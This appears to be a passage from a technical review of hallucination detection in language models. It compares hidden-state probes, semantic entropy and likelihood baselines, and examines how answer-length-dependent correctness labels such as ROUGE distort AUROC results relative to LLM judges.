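| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 0.573 | 0.538 | 0.575 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.645 | 0.627 | 0.619 |
| SciQ, GPT-4o | 0.700 | 0.663 | 0.648 |
| SciQ, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.717 | 0.568 | 0.555 |
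| GSM-Hard, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.715 | 0.520 | 0.567 |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 72B | 0.679 | 0.507 | 0.580 |

The comparison favors the phrases over the likelihoods, because only the phrases had graded training data. Duan and colleagues also prompted the models to reason step by step before answering, so the G-NLL apparently covers all of the reasoning, where very few tokens state the answer. The margin is largest on GSM-Hard, a set of mathematics problems with large numbers, where the reasoning matters most. The likelihood of a separate short answer would have been a fairer baseline.

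Kadavath and colleagues also trained their models to predict, from the question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. The models produced this probability through a small added output layer instead of stating it in text. The predictions worked well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, they still separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't to some extent, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

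## The case for classifiers trained on hidden states

Kadavath and colleagues had to train their models further to make them predict their own accuracy, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Researchers record the hidden states while the model answers questions, then train the probe, a small separate classifier, to distinguish the states behind wrong answers from those behind right ones.

### How a probe is built

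At every token, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. A linear probe takes one of these lists, $h$, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is wrong:

$$\hat{p}(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, and the probe had weights 0.8, −1.0 and 0.5, with $b = -0.6$. The sum would be $0.96 + 0.50 + 0.15 - 0.60 = 1.01$, and the probe would estimate a 73 per cent chance that the answer is wrong.

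To find the weights, researchers collect answers from the model and grade them. With $y_i = 1$ for a wrong answer and $y_i = -1$ for a right one, logistic regression chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i(w^\top h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second term keeps the weights small. A probe often has more weights than training examples, so it could otherwise fit the examples perfectly without learning anything general.

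Training a probe also requires choosing a layer and a token position. The last layer mostly encodes information for predicting the next token, so the best layers tend to come earlier. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found the best results in layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral models, and 19 to 25 of 28 for a Qwen model. Researchers usually try every layer and keep the one that does best on a validation set. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the two standard token positions, one just before the model starts to answer and one near the end of the finished answer. A probe at the earlier position can flag a question before the model has written anything.

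A trained probe takes very little compute to run. Llama 2 7B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per answer, while the model needs billions per token. Training takes more work because someone has to grade the training answers, and the probe's weights fit only the model and layer it was trained on. The method also requires access to hidden states, which companies generally don't offer for their commercial models.

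### Information that the probabilities may lack

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave an early argument for why classifiers trained on hidden states should work. A model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by calling this an old misconception, while it would continue differently after a true statement. Predicting the next words well therefore requires some representation of whether the last statement was true. That representation may come too late to prevent the error, because the model writes one token at a time, and after a beginning like "Pluto is the smallest", few true endings remain. The model computes each token's probability before the sentence is complete, but the hidden state at the end can reflect the whole sentence.

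Azaria and Mitchell (2023) wrote 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and ran them through two language models. They trained a small three-layer neural network, the probe, to classify the statements from a model's hidden states, and always tested it on a topic absent from its training data. With hidden states from the best layer of each model, the probe's average accuracy was 71 per cent for OPT-6.7B and 83 per cent for Llama 2 7B, against 50 per cent for guessing. A baseline that checked whether OPT gave a statement a higher probability after "It is true that" or after "It is false that" reached only 56 per cent. On 245 statements that OPT had generated itself, the probe's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76, depending on the layer.

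Azaria and Mitchell also argue that raw sentence probability is unreliable because it depends on length and on how common the words are. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability over 10,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". But these are free-standing sentences of different lengths. A detector for question answering compares answers conditional on their questions, which removes much of this problem, though not the effect of length. Azaria and Mitchell accept that probability can help choose between two similar sentences. For example, OPT gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a higher probability than the same sentence with "baseball".

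Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared probes with better versions of the simple scores. They let the models answer freely, then used a language model to find the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They computed every score both in its usual form and on those tokens alone. These are AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, on WinoBias (which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person when gender stereotypes interfere) and on mathematics:

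| Score | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, WinoBias | Mistral, maths | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, WinoBias | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token score, whole answer | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
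| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe on the exact answer performed best in every comparison. On TriviaQA, much of its lead over the mean token score disappears when that score is also computed on the exact answer tokens. The lead falls from 0.25 to 0.10 for Mistral and from 0.17 to 0.04 for Llama. The comparison does not include G-NLL.

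The gap on WinoBias is far larger, and the probe at the end of the question reaches 0.80 or more before the model has answered. This probe may be detecting sentences that go against a stereotype, which models tend to get wrong. That is useful, but it concerns the type of question and not the particular answer.

A second experiment is better evidence that hidden states contain information about particular answers. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. On some groups of questions, this was 30 to 40 points more accurate than the other ways of choosing. The gains were large when the model usually gave a wrong answer but sometimes the right one, and when it gave a right and a wrong answer about equally often. Majority voting can't do well on such questions, so the probe must be using something other than how often an answer appears.

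The information also seems to be separate from a model's stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction in hidden-state space that predicts accuracy is nearly at right angles to the one behind verbalized confidence. If so, a model's poor stated confidence doesn't show that its hidden states lack the information.

### Training on correctness or on semantic entropy

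Grading answers requires reference answers, which most real questions lack. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a question's semantic entropy instead of whether an answer is correct. For each training question they took the hidden state from one greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and computed the discrete version of semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, at the cut-off that kept the values closest to their group's average, and trained a logistic regression to predict the group. After training, the probe needs no sampling, only a single answer, or none if it uses the hidden state at the last token of the question.

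The probes used up to 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for full sentences, from TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ (biomedical questions). Each probe took the hidden states of five neighbouring layers as input. The correctness probes had the same amount of training data.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe had learned about uncertainty or about some accidental feature of the questions. When they added TriviaQA's passages, which contain the answers, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy, which had clustered around 0.9, also fell, even though the probe was trained only on questions without passages.

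When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, the two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of the correctness probe to 0.028 in favour of the entropy probe over six settings. This is a good result for the entropy probes, which had no information about which answers were right. On datasets that the probes had not trained on, the entropy probes were better in every setting:

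| Model and answer type | AUROC lead of the entropy probe | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, short | 0.105 | 0.035 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Llama 2 7B, short | 0.077 | 0.013 |
| Llama 2 70B, short | 0.079 | 0.030 |
| Llama 2 70B, sentences | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3 70B, sentences | 0.062 | 0.019 |

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so hidden states should reflect it more directly than correctness, which depends on facts outside the model. Their probes predicted entropy more accurately than the correctness probes predicted correctness. They also suggest that a correctness probe may learn features that correlate with accuracy in only one dataset. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. However, an entropy probe probably misses errors the model makes consistently, as semantic entropy does.

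Semantic entropy itself, length-normalized predictive entropy, and a version of P(True) that includes ten sampled answers in the prompt all outperformed the entropy probes on new datasets, but these sampling methods used about ten times as much compute. Kossen and colleagues still conclude that their probes are the best choice for uncertainty quantification when compute is limited.

That conclusion depends on which other low-compute methods the study tested. Its likelihood baseline was the length-normalized log-likelihood of a single answer, which did worse than the raw likelihood in later tests by Aichberger and colleagues. The raw likelihood also needs no training data, so it can't lose accuracy from a mismatch between training and test data. The study therefore leaves open whether a semantic entropy probe beats G-NLL on a new dataset.

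### Moving to new datasets

Orgad and colleagues tested correctness probes on every pairing of their ten datasets. On datasets they had not trained on, most probes had an AUROC above chance, but they rarely beat the lowest token score on the exact answer, which needs no training. The exceptions were pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The above-chance results are therefore weaker evidence for a general signal of truth than they appear.

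Their raw figures also favor the probes. If a probe ranked answers backwards on a new dataset, with an AUROC of 0.3, they counted it as 0.7, because the signal was present but reversed. A user who didn't know the signal had reversed would do worse than random guessing.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, confirmed the pattern with seven datasets and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all test factual recall, but not to or from biology questions or mathematics. Probes trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh still had much lower AUROCs than probes trained on the seventh. A more flexible probe that combined 16 small networks did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

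They explain this by comparing the probes' weight vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was below 0.5 for most pairs of datasets, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. "Orthogonal" seems too strong a word. Hidden states in their main model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so vectors with a similarity of 0.3 would still have a good deal in common. Similarity between vectors explained only 35 per cent of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new dataset. The practical result doesn't depend on this geometric explanation.

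Azizian and colleagues also tested probes on unfamiliar tasks. They trained on all datasets but one and aimed to accept at most 30 per cent of the wrong answers in the one left out. Two of their three rules for setting the threshold used conformal prediction, which picks a threshold from held-out examples and guarantees the error rate as long as new questions resemble those examples.

| Rule for the threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
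|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

On average, the first two rules came close to the target, but in the worst fifth of cases the default rule let through more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The third rule was safe because it rejected most answers, including about three quarters of the right ones.

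A small change in wording can make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. Probes from layers 4 to 10 had near-perfect AUROCs on the original statements but AUROCs close to 0 on the negated ones, meaning they almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. Probes from middle layers worked on both. Validation scores from one dataset would not have revealed this difference between layers.

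High scores on one dataset can also come from how the dataset was made. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors in *PARALLAX* and found that on HaluEval, a popular benchmark, a simple measure of word similarity between the false and reference answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model. They then used two datasets whose prompts don't contain the answer. On HaluBench, two supervised probes reached about 0.91, while the methods that don't use labels, including semantic entropy probes, were near chance. On RAGTruth, where the task is to stay faithful to source passages, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

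This result is limited evidence for supervised probes. Training and test questions came from the same corpus in an 80/20 split, so the 0.91 does not measure transfer. The answers and labels in both sets were apparently fixed in advance. If so, the models were processing text that other systems had written, and methods that measure a model's uncertainty about its own answer would probably do badly on that task.

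### Labels for one side only

Probes are trained on graded answers, while the likelihood and stated-confidence baselines usually are not. These labels can help in ways that have little to do with hidden states. Suppose a model answers 40 of 50 yes-or-no questions correctly, but only 20 of 50 open questions. A probe that only detects the question type, and rates all open questions as riskier, would have an AUROC of 0.71 without separating right from wrong answers within either type. Kossen and colleagues saw signs of this on BioASQ, the only one of their datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Probes on Llama 2 7B predicted semantic entropy there very well even from early layers, probably by detecting the question type.

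A probe can legitimately use question difficulty, since a system that withholds doubtful answers benefits from knowing which questions are hard. But the labels used to train a probe could also improve a simple score, so a fair comparison should use them for both.

At a minimum, labels can be used to correct calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with an 8-billion-parameter language model's stated confidence on forecasting questions. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93 per cent confidence, it was right 70 per cent of the time. The probe also remained better calibrated on questions from two news sources outside its training data, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on one of them.

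Part of that advantage comes from comparing a fitted score with an unfitted one. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), probes had the best raw calibration error and Brier score. The researchers then applied Platt scaling to every method, using graded answers to fit a two-parameter curve from scores to probabilities. After scaling, the output-based scores mostly had lower calibration error than the probes, though a linear probe still had a slightly better Brier score than any other method. Scaling doesn't change the order in which each method ranks answers, so these results don't settle which method ranks them better.

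A stronger test is to train a second classifier on simple features of the answer, such as its length and token probabilities. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this for Ouro-RLTT, a model of 2.6 billion parameters that runs its layers four times per token. The first test used 680 answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. The classifiers took features of the reasoning up to the final answer:

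| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.569 |
| Length | 0.687 |
| Length and token probabilities | 0.731 |
| Hidden states | 0.745 |
| All of these | 0.797 |

A classifier trained on labelled data using length and probability scored within 0.014 of one using hidden states. Adding hidden states to length and probability still improved the score by 0.066 (95 per cent interval 0.021 to 0.112). On a set of logic puzzles, the gain from hidden states was 0.111. This suggests that hidden states hold extra information, though much less than a comparison with raw token probabilities would imply.

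These results come from one small model in a single-author preprint, which reports problems with its own mathematics test. The point where the text was cut depended on the reference answer, and many answers were marked wrong only because they had reached the length limit. When Kirin gave the simple classifier the difficulty and length of each question, the gain from hidden states stayed at 0.106 on the original logic puzzles but was only 0.032 on 599 new ones, with an interval that included zero.

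Kirin tried to separate difficulty from correctness by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning gave the right answer the better score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs, which difficulty can't explain. But a language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens predicted correctness about as well, so much of the information is probably in the visible text.

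*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared a probe with a supervised baseline, an ensemble of decision trees trained on features of the text. The probe had an AUROC of 0.814 for a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.809 for one with 8 billion, while the baseline had 0.778 and 0.773. Adding the probe's score to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.04 for both models. A logistic regression on the same text features reached only 0.755 and 0.738, so using it as the baseline would have increased the probe's apparent lead from about 0.04 to 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.07 for the larger.

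Neither study used the short factual questions on which most detectors are compared. *PARALLAX* includes a classifier trained on statistics of the token log-probabilities, such as their mean, minimum and slope. Hussain and Kantarcioglu name only the two hidden-state probes as consistently better than chance, which suggests that this classifier did worse, although the caveat about reading other systems' answers also applies to it. For short answers that a model wrote itself, a probe still needs to be compared with a classifier trained on likelihood and length, using the same training labels for both and a test dataset that neither was trained on. The likelihood-and-length classifier might also transfer poorly, because the typical length of a right answer varies from task to task.

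## Whether the results depend on how answers are marked correct

In most of these experiments, an automatic rule marked the answers as right or wrong. An AUROC therefore measures how well a detector's scores match the rule's labels, which can differ from the truth. Probes also train on these labels. Random labeling mistakes make every detector look worse than it is without changing their order, but the order can change if the mistakes depend on something that also affects a detector's score, such as the length of the answer.

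### Ways to mark an answer

ROUGE, a measure first designed for scoring summaries, compares the words of an answer with those of the reference. The version called ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If the series has $m$ words, the answer $n$ words and the reference $k$ words, the recall is $m/k$, the precision is $m/n$, and the F1 score combines the two:

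$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{n+k}$$

An answer counts as correct if its score passes a threshold. Santilli and colleagues list thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 in published detection studies, with 0.5 the most common. ROUGE-1 and the SQuAD score are similar, but ignore word order.

Embedding-based methods compare meanings instead of words. SentenceBERT turns each text into a list of numbers and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists, while BERTScore matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. Both need a threshold to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. An LLM judge is given the question, the reference and the answer, and outputs whether the answer matches the reference. AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare pairs of texts, is used in much the same way but outputs a score.

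*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The model replied, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813," and the reference answer was "1813". The reply is correct, but it has 12 words and shares only one with the reference, so its F1 score is 2/13, or about 0.15.

| Label | Score | Mark |
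|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.15 | Wrong |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.15 | Right |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 1.00 | Right |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.9 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| Cosine similarity, threshold 0.4 | 0.6 | Right |
| LLM judge | – | Right |

F1 depends strongly on answer length. When the reference is one word and an answer of $n$ words contains it, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, which is below 0.5 for answers of four or more words and below 0.3 for answers of six or more. At either threshold, almost every full-sentence answer counts as wrong, including "The capital city of Greece is Athens."

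Word overlap can also make a wrong answer look right. Janiak and colleagues cite a question about the number of episodes in a television season, where the model's answer, "23 episodes", gets an F1 score of 0.5 against the reference, "24 episodes". They found, however, that the penalty for length was the most frequent kind of error.

### What random labelling errors do

Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, $b$ the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, and $A$ the detector's true AUROC. The measured AUROC compares one answer labelled right with one labelled wrong. Four things can be true of such a pair:

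| What the two answers really are | Probability | Chance that the answer labelled wrong has the higher uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| One right and one wrong, as labelled | $ab$ | $A$ |
| Both right | $a(1-b)$ | $1/2$ |
| Both wrong | $(1-a)b$ | $1/2$ |
| One right and one wrong, with the labels swapped | $(1-a)(1-b)$ | $1-A$ |

The chances in the last column assume that the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Two right answers are then equally likely to come in either order, even if one of them has the wrong label. Multiplying the two columns and adding up gives the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive, and it simplifies to

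$$\hat{A} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (a + b - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the measured AUROC. The factor $a+b-1$ is the same for every detector. As long as the labels are better than guessing, it lies between 0 and 1, so random errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 in the same proportion and leave the order unchanged.

If right and wrong answers are equally common and 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 and the factor is 0.8. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of $0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.74$, and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 has a measured AUROC of 0.70. The gap between them shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04.

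Class imbalance makes the shrinkage worse. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right. Flipping 10 per cent of the labels moves 9 right answers into the group labelled wrong, which keeps 9 of the 10 answers that really are wrong. Half of that group is now mislabelled. These are the results for a flip rate of 10 per cent:

| Share of answers that are right | $a$ | $b$ | Reading of a true AUROC of 0.80 | Reading of a true gap of 0.05 |
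|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.040 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.033 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.024 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.016 |

The figures are the same if most answers are wrong. Labelling errors shrink the measured gap between two methods, but not the noise from using a limited number of questions. When a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, detecting the same difference therefore takes roughly four times as many questions as it would with perfect labels. This will matter more as models improve and get more of the standard questions right.

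The relation predates research on hallucinations. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same linear formula for text classification. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 study with the related result that the classifier with the best AUROC on randomly mislabelled training data also has the best AUROC on clean data. Random labelling errors should therefore do limited harm to probes with plenty of training data, although most probes are not trained to maximize AUROC directly.

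### When the errors depend on the score

The result changes if labelling errors and uncertainty scores have a common cause, such as answer length. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers are right, that half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones are long, and that the rule marks every long answer wrong. Only 25 answers are then labelled right, all of them short and truly right. The 75 labelled wrong are the 50 wrong answers and the 25 long right ones.

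A detector that treats long answers as uncertain has a true AUROC of 0.5 here, since length is unrelated to correctness. Against these labels it gets 0.83, because two thirds of the answers labelled wrong are long and none of those labelled right are. A useful detector with a true AUROC of 0.75, whose scores don't depend on length, gets only 0.67. The length-based detector therefore looks better, and adding more questions would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

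According to Santilli and colleagues, the measured AUROC is too high if the marking rule is more likely to wrongly accept answers to which the detector gives high confidence, and too low if the mistakes go the other way. Answer length is the easiest shared cause of detector scores and marking errors to find, but they suggest others, such as unusual words in a correct answer, which could lower both its likelihood and its overlap with the reference.

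Random errors in the correctness labels can only pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5. If a published AUROC is much higher with labels that agree poorly with human judgements than with labels that agree well, the label errors are probably linked to the detector's score.

### Checking the labels against people

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with seven kinds of correctness label, and used several thresholds for some of the labels. The answers came from four instruction-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for one brief but complete sentence.

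They also had people mark 450 of Qwen2.5's answers, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. Four people marked each answer by comparing it with the reference, without using their own knowledge. The table shows Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged over the four annotators:

| Label | All 450 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
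|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| SentenceBERT, threshold 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
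| LLM judge (Qwen2.5 72B) | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Another annotator | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The overlap labels agreed poorly with people, and no single threshold suited all three datasets, since 0.1 was better on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SimpleQA. Labels at the most common threshold, 0.5, had no agreement with people, as expected from the formula for F1 when the answers are sentences and the references are a word or two.

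ROUGE-L recall did much better, because extra words in the answer don't lower it. But a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers, which is one reason Santilli and colleagues prefer judges.

When right and wrong answers are equally common and the errors are random, kappa equals the factor $a+b-1$. With a kappa of 0.83, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.75. This estimate is rough because the annotators also make mistakes, but it suggests that most large differences would still be visible despite the judge's errors.

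### How length links the scores to the labels

Changing how answers were marked correct changed both the detectors' AUROCs and their ranking. Two baselines that used only answer length, in tokens or characters, were competitive with the real detectors under most labels based on overlap or embeddings, but ranked last under the LLM judge and AlignScore.

Rank correlations help explain this. In the table below, a negative correlation with length means the detector is less confident in longer answers. A positive correlation with a label means answers are marked right more often when the detector is more confident in them.

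| Score | With length | With ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | With LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sequence probability | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Semantic entropy, raw probabilities | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on overlap labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on judge labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Answer length had a correlation of −0.6 with the overlap label and about zero with the judge's label. Raw sequence probability is therefore close to a measure of length on these answers, and it agrees with the overlap label mainly because that label also depends on length. Santilli and colleagues think this may explain why sequence probability ranked so high in earlier tests with the LM-Polygraph toolkit. Perplexity has the opposite problem because it favours long answers, which the overlap rule marks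 wrong.

The two probes show that bad labels also damage training. The probe trained on overlap labels mostly learned to detect long answers and was almost useless at predicting the judge's decisions, while the probe trained on judge labels correlated more strongly with those decisions than any other method.

The correlations above favour the normalized likelihood, whereas Aichberger and colleagues found the raw likelihood well ahead in a test on full sentences that also used an LLM judge. The correlations are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of AUROCs. They are rounded to one decimal and may mix datasets with different typical answer lengths, which would hurt the raw likelihood because it depends on length. But they are a reason to doubt that the raw likelihood is always the better baseline for sentences.

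The choice of label mattered less to the ranking when answers were short phrases. When Aichberger and colleagues replaced word overlap with an LLM judge, every average fell by about 0.1, and the greedy likelihood's lead over the best entropy measure fell from 0.018 to 0.011. Some of that lead may have come from the overlap labels, but most of it remained.

### The same detectors under ROUGE and under a judge

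Janiak and colleagues ran the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 3,600 to 4,200 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD without its passages. The prompt asked for an answer "as briefly as possible" and included either no examples or five. They graded one low-temperature answer per question twice, with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

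Besides familiar scores, they tested three that use hidden states without any training. Eigenscore measures how much the hidden states of ten sampled answers differ. LogDet and effective rank measure the spread of the hidden states within an answer. Janiak and colleagues adapted effective rank for hallucination detection themselves, and they treat its decline under the judge as a warning about how ROUGE can mislead developers. These are AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for the prompt without examples:

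| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
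| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

The largest drop among the real detectors was for perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The abstract's figure of up to 45.9 per cent is this drop divided by the lower score. Divided by the higher score, it is 31 per cent. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

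Semantic entropy was the most stable method overall. Its score rose slightly for Llama and fell by 0.07 for Mistral, where length-normalized entropy fell by less. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy also had the highest average score in three of the four combinations of model and prompt. The exception was Llama with five examples, where perplexity scored 0.784 and semantic entropy 0.773. These results support the sampling methods, because their lead over perplexity doesn't depend on flawed labels. But perplexity was the only measure tested that uses the likelihood of a single answer, so the test doesn't show that semantic entropy beats the raw likelihood.

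The ROUGE overlap rule was far too strict with Mistral. It marked 7.8 per cent of the answers to Natural Questions right, while the judge marked 39.0 per cent right, so ROUGE rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. Putting five examples in the prompt taught the models to give shorter answers and narrowed the gap. With Llama on Natural Questions, the two rules then gave accuracies of 28.1 and 29.2 per cent, and the average AUROC of perplexity was the same under both.

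Perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 may also be the result of reversing the score. For Mistral, Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity falls as answers get longer (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE marks long answers wrong. Answers marked wrong should therefore tend to have lower perplexity, which would give an AUROC below 0.5 if high perplexity were treated as a sign of error. Yet none of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers reversed any score that ranked answers backwards, although they don't mention doing so. If they did, the AUROC before the reversal was 0.148, and anyone who treated high perplexity as a warning would have tended to flag the answers that ROUGE marked right.

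### Length as a detector

Under ROUGE, length alone had the highest average AUROC of any score for both models, 0.908 for Mistral and 0.790 for Llama. Under the judge, its average AUROC fell to 0.64 for both, which is still well above chance and, for Mistral, higher than perplexity's.

With five examples in the prompt, length did better. These are the averages under the judge:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
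|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that length can rival complex detectors. That is fair for Mistral, but no length score beat semantic entropy on average for either model. The two best length scores need ten extra samples, so they avoid only the step of comparing the samples' meanings. The standard deviation of length is a crude measure of self-consistency, since samples that differ in length usually differ in content.

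A further experiment changed length while keeping content fixed. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and recomputed the AUROC each time:

| Dataset | Original | One repeat | Two repeats | Four repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Repeating an answer can change its label under F1. "The capital is Athens" has an F1 score of 0.4 against the reference "Athens". Written twice, it scores 0.22 and falls below the usual threshold of 0.3, although it is just as true. Repetition also separates long answers more clearly from short ones, which improves the results of any detection score linked to length.

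The experiment shows the flaw in the overlap labels well, but it is less useful for comparing detectors. The paper doesn't name the detector behind these figures, and the starting values match those of perplexity on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but not on SQuAD. The paper also doesn't run the experiment with the judge's labels, which should hardly change when an answer repeats itself.

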